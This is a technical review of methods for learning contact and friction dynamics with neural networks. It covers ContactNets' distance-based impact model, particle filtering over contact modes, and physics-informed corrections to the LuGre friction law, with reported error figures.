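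A misplaced switch can make the model predict that a resting block will move. Suppose the learned switch is at a velocity of 0.048 instead of 0, and the real block is at rest with the spring stretched by 0.3. The model treats zero velocity as backward motion, so its friction pushes the block forwards. The block speeds up to 0.048 and stays at that speed until the spring's stretch reaches about 0.5. The model's friction does positive work on the block, which real friction with a stationary floor can't do.

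Placing the switch slightly wrong can also remove most of the benefit. In the ice-age model without noise, the recovered plane was only 0.34° off, but replacing it with the true plane cut the error in the band from 0.019 to 0.002.

Flat surfaces are a strong restriction too. Murari and colleagues suggest finding several planes one at a time, removing each plane's points before searching for the next. This worked on artificial points scattered around three lines, but if two surfaces are close together, the first fit can include points that belong to the second surface. Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations*, allow curved surfaces, but they assume that each law is linear or polynomial. They alternate between assigning data points to laws and refitting the laws, then separate the groups with a polynomial boundary.

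### Learning distances instead of jumps

*ContactNets* describes a way to model impacts in which a network learns the distance between two objects and a conventional contact solver uses it to compute the jump in velocity. For example, the height of a cube's corner above the floor changes smoothly as the cube moves, so a network can learn it easily. The solver then applies three rules: the distance can't be negative, contact forces can only push, and there is no force unless the distance is zero. The solver produces the velocity jump when the distance reaches zero, so no network has to represent it.

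Training such a model by comparing predicted and observed motion is difficult. If the learned floor is slightly too low, a predicted landing may become a miss, so the error jumps as the floor moves. *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation* (2025) compares this to finding the position of a step by squared error. A tiny shift of the step usually doesn't move it past any data points, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the step.

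*ContactNets* avoids this by asking which contact force would best explain each observed movement. Consider a mass that receives an upward impulse F and ends at height h, and let g be the learned height of the floor. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the loss is the smallest value, over all impulses λ ≥ 0, of

(h − g)²λ² + (F − λ)²

The first term penalises a force that acts away from the floor, and the second penalises a force that fails to explain the observed impulse. The best choice is λ = F/(1 + (h − g)²), which gives a loss of

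F²(h − g)² / (1 + (h − g)²)

This loss is a smooth function of g with its minimum at g = h, so gradient descent can move the floor to the right height. The full loss for the cube adds penalties for penetration and for friction that doesn't oppose sliding.

On the real acrylic cube, a *ContactNets* model trained on 32 tosses predicted position about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and predicted rotation better. The ordinary network predicted that the cube would sink into the floor by more than 20% of its width on average, compared with just under 2% for the better of the two *ContactNets* models. Errors in learning gravity don't explain the gap, because the ordinary network had the correct free motion built in. Graph networks later predicted tosses of this cube well without explicit contact rules, so distances and a solver help but aren't essential.

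*ContactNets* requires much prior knowledge. The researchers assumed that they knew the cube's mass and how it moves without contact, that the objects were rigid, and that impacts did not bounce. They also started training from the true corner positions with large random errors added. Learning the distances with only a network and no explicit corners was difficult because the initial network could represent a ceiling above the cube instead of a floor below it.

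If the learned distance is wrong, the impact stays sharp but happens at the wrong moment. If the model places a corner 5 millimetres too far out, a corner falling at 1.5 metres per second lands about 3 milliseconds early, and the cube comes to rest slightly tilted. This error is often milder than reversed friction, but an early landing can still change which way a cube tumbles.

*Simultaneous Learning of Contact and Continuous Dynamics* (Bianchini, Halm and Posa, 2023) removes the need to know the free motion exactly by adding a network that corrects the smooth accelerations, with penalties to keep its output small and smooth. Weight decay makes contact unrealistically soft in an ordinary network, but not here, because the learned geometry and friction produce the abrupt changes in motion. A bias toward smooth functions is then an advantage. On the real cube, the paper's models beat both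 an ordinary network and a simulator trained on prediction error by every measure. For a jointed object, they predicted position better than the alternatives, but no method predicted its rotation well over long periods.

In *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks* (Hochlehnert, Sæmundsson and colleagues, 2021), one network learns the smooth forces, another predicts whether objects are touching, and a standard bounce formula changes the velocity when they are. Training the second network requires a signal marking when contact occurred, such as the output of an ideal touch sensor.

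With this signal, the error for a simulated bouncing ball was 0.067 in the illustrated run. Without it, the error was 7.578, worse than the 6.778 of an ordinary network. The model without touch data had fitted noise with false contacts and real bounces with a smooth force. The illustrated run with touch was better than average. Over five runs, the average error was 1.9 with touch, compared with 6.6 for ordinary networks. Adding the touch signal to an ordinary network's input reduced its average only to 4.8, so the network needed a way to turn contact into a jump as well as the information that contact had occurred.

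### Keeping several modes in play

A model can also have an explicit list of modes, such as free motion, sticking and sliding, with a separate law for each. Methods differ widely in how much a researcher has to know in advance. *Hybrid-time PINNs* assumes that the modes and the possible transitions between them are known, along with the form of every law, guard and reset. Training only has to find unknown parameters, such as a ball's bounciness. If the assumed guard has the wrong form, no parameter value can put the switch in the right place. At the other extreme, *CHyLL* (2025) describes a method that learns a system's motion from recorded time series alone, without any modes, guards or resets.

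When sensor data is incomplete, the current mode may be uncertain. For example, a robot with a blocked camera may not be able to detect whether its gripper has touched a cup. *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) addresses this with a model called VHyDRO. It tracks many guesses about the current state and mode, called particles, and gives more weight to those that fit new observations. A trained network proposes how each particle should change. If the network assigns almost no probability to a contact that actually happens, no particle follows it, and later observations can't recover it.

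VHyDRO therefore draws some proposals from the model's own law for changing modes:

mixture = (1 − λ) × network's proposal + λ × model's transition law

Suppose the network gives an impact a probability of 0.01%, the transition law gives it 10%, and λ is 0.2. With 100 particles, the network alone would put an average of 0.01 particles on the impact, while the mixture would put about two there. If the next observation fits an impact, those two can receive most of the weight.

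In simulated tasks with 90% occlusion, the mixture raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 36% to 76%. But when the view was clear, coverage was only 16% for the version that chose λ automatically, compared with 64% without the mixture. The method seems most useful when the mode is hard to observe.

Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether separate modes make it easier to recover a system's equations. On four simulated systems, the error in the coefficients was 0.6% with modes and 109% without them. The test was favourable because the researchers fixed the number of modes and supplied a short list of possible terms.

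A misplaced boundary between modes puts some data in the wrong group. A few sticking points grouped with the sliding ones, for example, would distort the law for sliding, although the experiments did not measure this effect separately. A missing mode is more serious, because if the transition law assigns zero probability to a contact, the mixture does too, and VHyDRO can't recover it. Papamichalis and Ruane judged the mode boundaries in the robot tests against labels calculated from movement rather than measured contact forces, so those boundaries are also uncertain.

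### Correcting a known friction law

The most conservative option is to keep a physical law, including its switch, and let a network adjust part of it. *Physics-informed machine learning for dry friction and backlash modeling in structural control* (Coble, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does this for a damper that protects buildings in earthquakes. In the damper, a steel band grips a drum and resists its rotation. When the drum reverses, the band goes slack for a moment before it grips again.

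They started from the LuGre model, a standard friction law in which friction builds up over a short distance after a reversal instead of jumping. In their version, the internal force y changes as

dy/dt = σ₀v [1 − sgn(v) y/g(v)]

where v is the velocity and g(v) is the friction limit at that velocity. The force moves toward g(v) in one direction of motion and −g(v) in the other. The coefficient σ₀ determines how quickly it gets there, and this is the only part that the network supplies. As long as σ₀ stays positive, the network can't change the final friction force or the velocity at which its direction reverses.

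Coble and colleagues trained the model on laboratory tests with steady back-and-forth motion and on five of six earthquake tests, then predicted the sixth. They repeated this for each earthquake test, and the overall error was 32.8% lower than the ordinary LuGre model's. The network had learned to lower σ₀ while the band was slack and raise it sharply when the band gripped.

The six tests were not fully independent of the training data. They came from three earthquakes, each at two strengths, so training always included the same earthquake at the other strength. In one of the six, the corrected model was 7% worse than the ordinary one. Models trained only on the steady motion were mostly inaccurate for earthquakes, so keeping the physical law did not ensure that the correction would work in new conditions.

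*Learning Transferable Friction Models and LuGre Identification Via Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes an even more constrained version, where training finds the LuGre parameters and the LuGre formula calculates the friction force. This needs less data, but the formula has to be right. For example, LuGre with a single constant σ₀ could not reproduce the slack band.

The switch in these models depends on the measured velocity. If a sensor reads 0.01 metres per second too high, the model's friction reverses when the damper is actually moving backwards at 0.01 metres per second. The network can partly compensate for this error by slowing the build-up of friction, but it can't move the switch. Checking the sensor's zero point would help more than further training.
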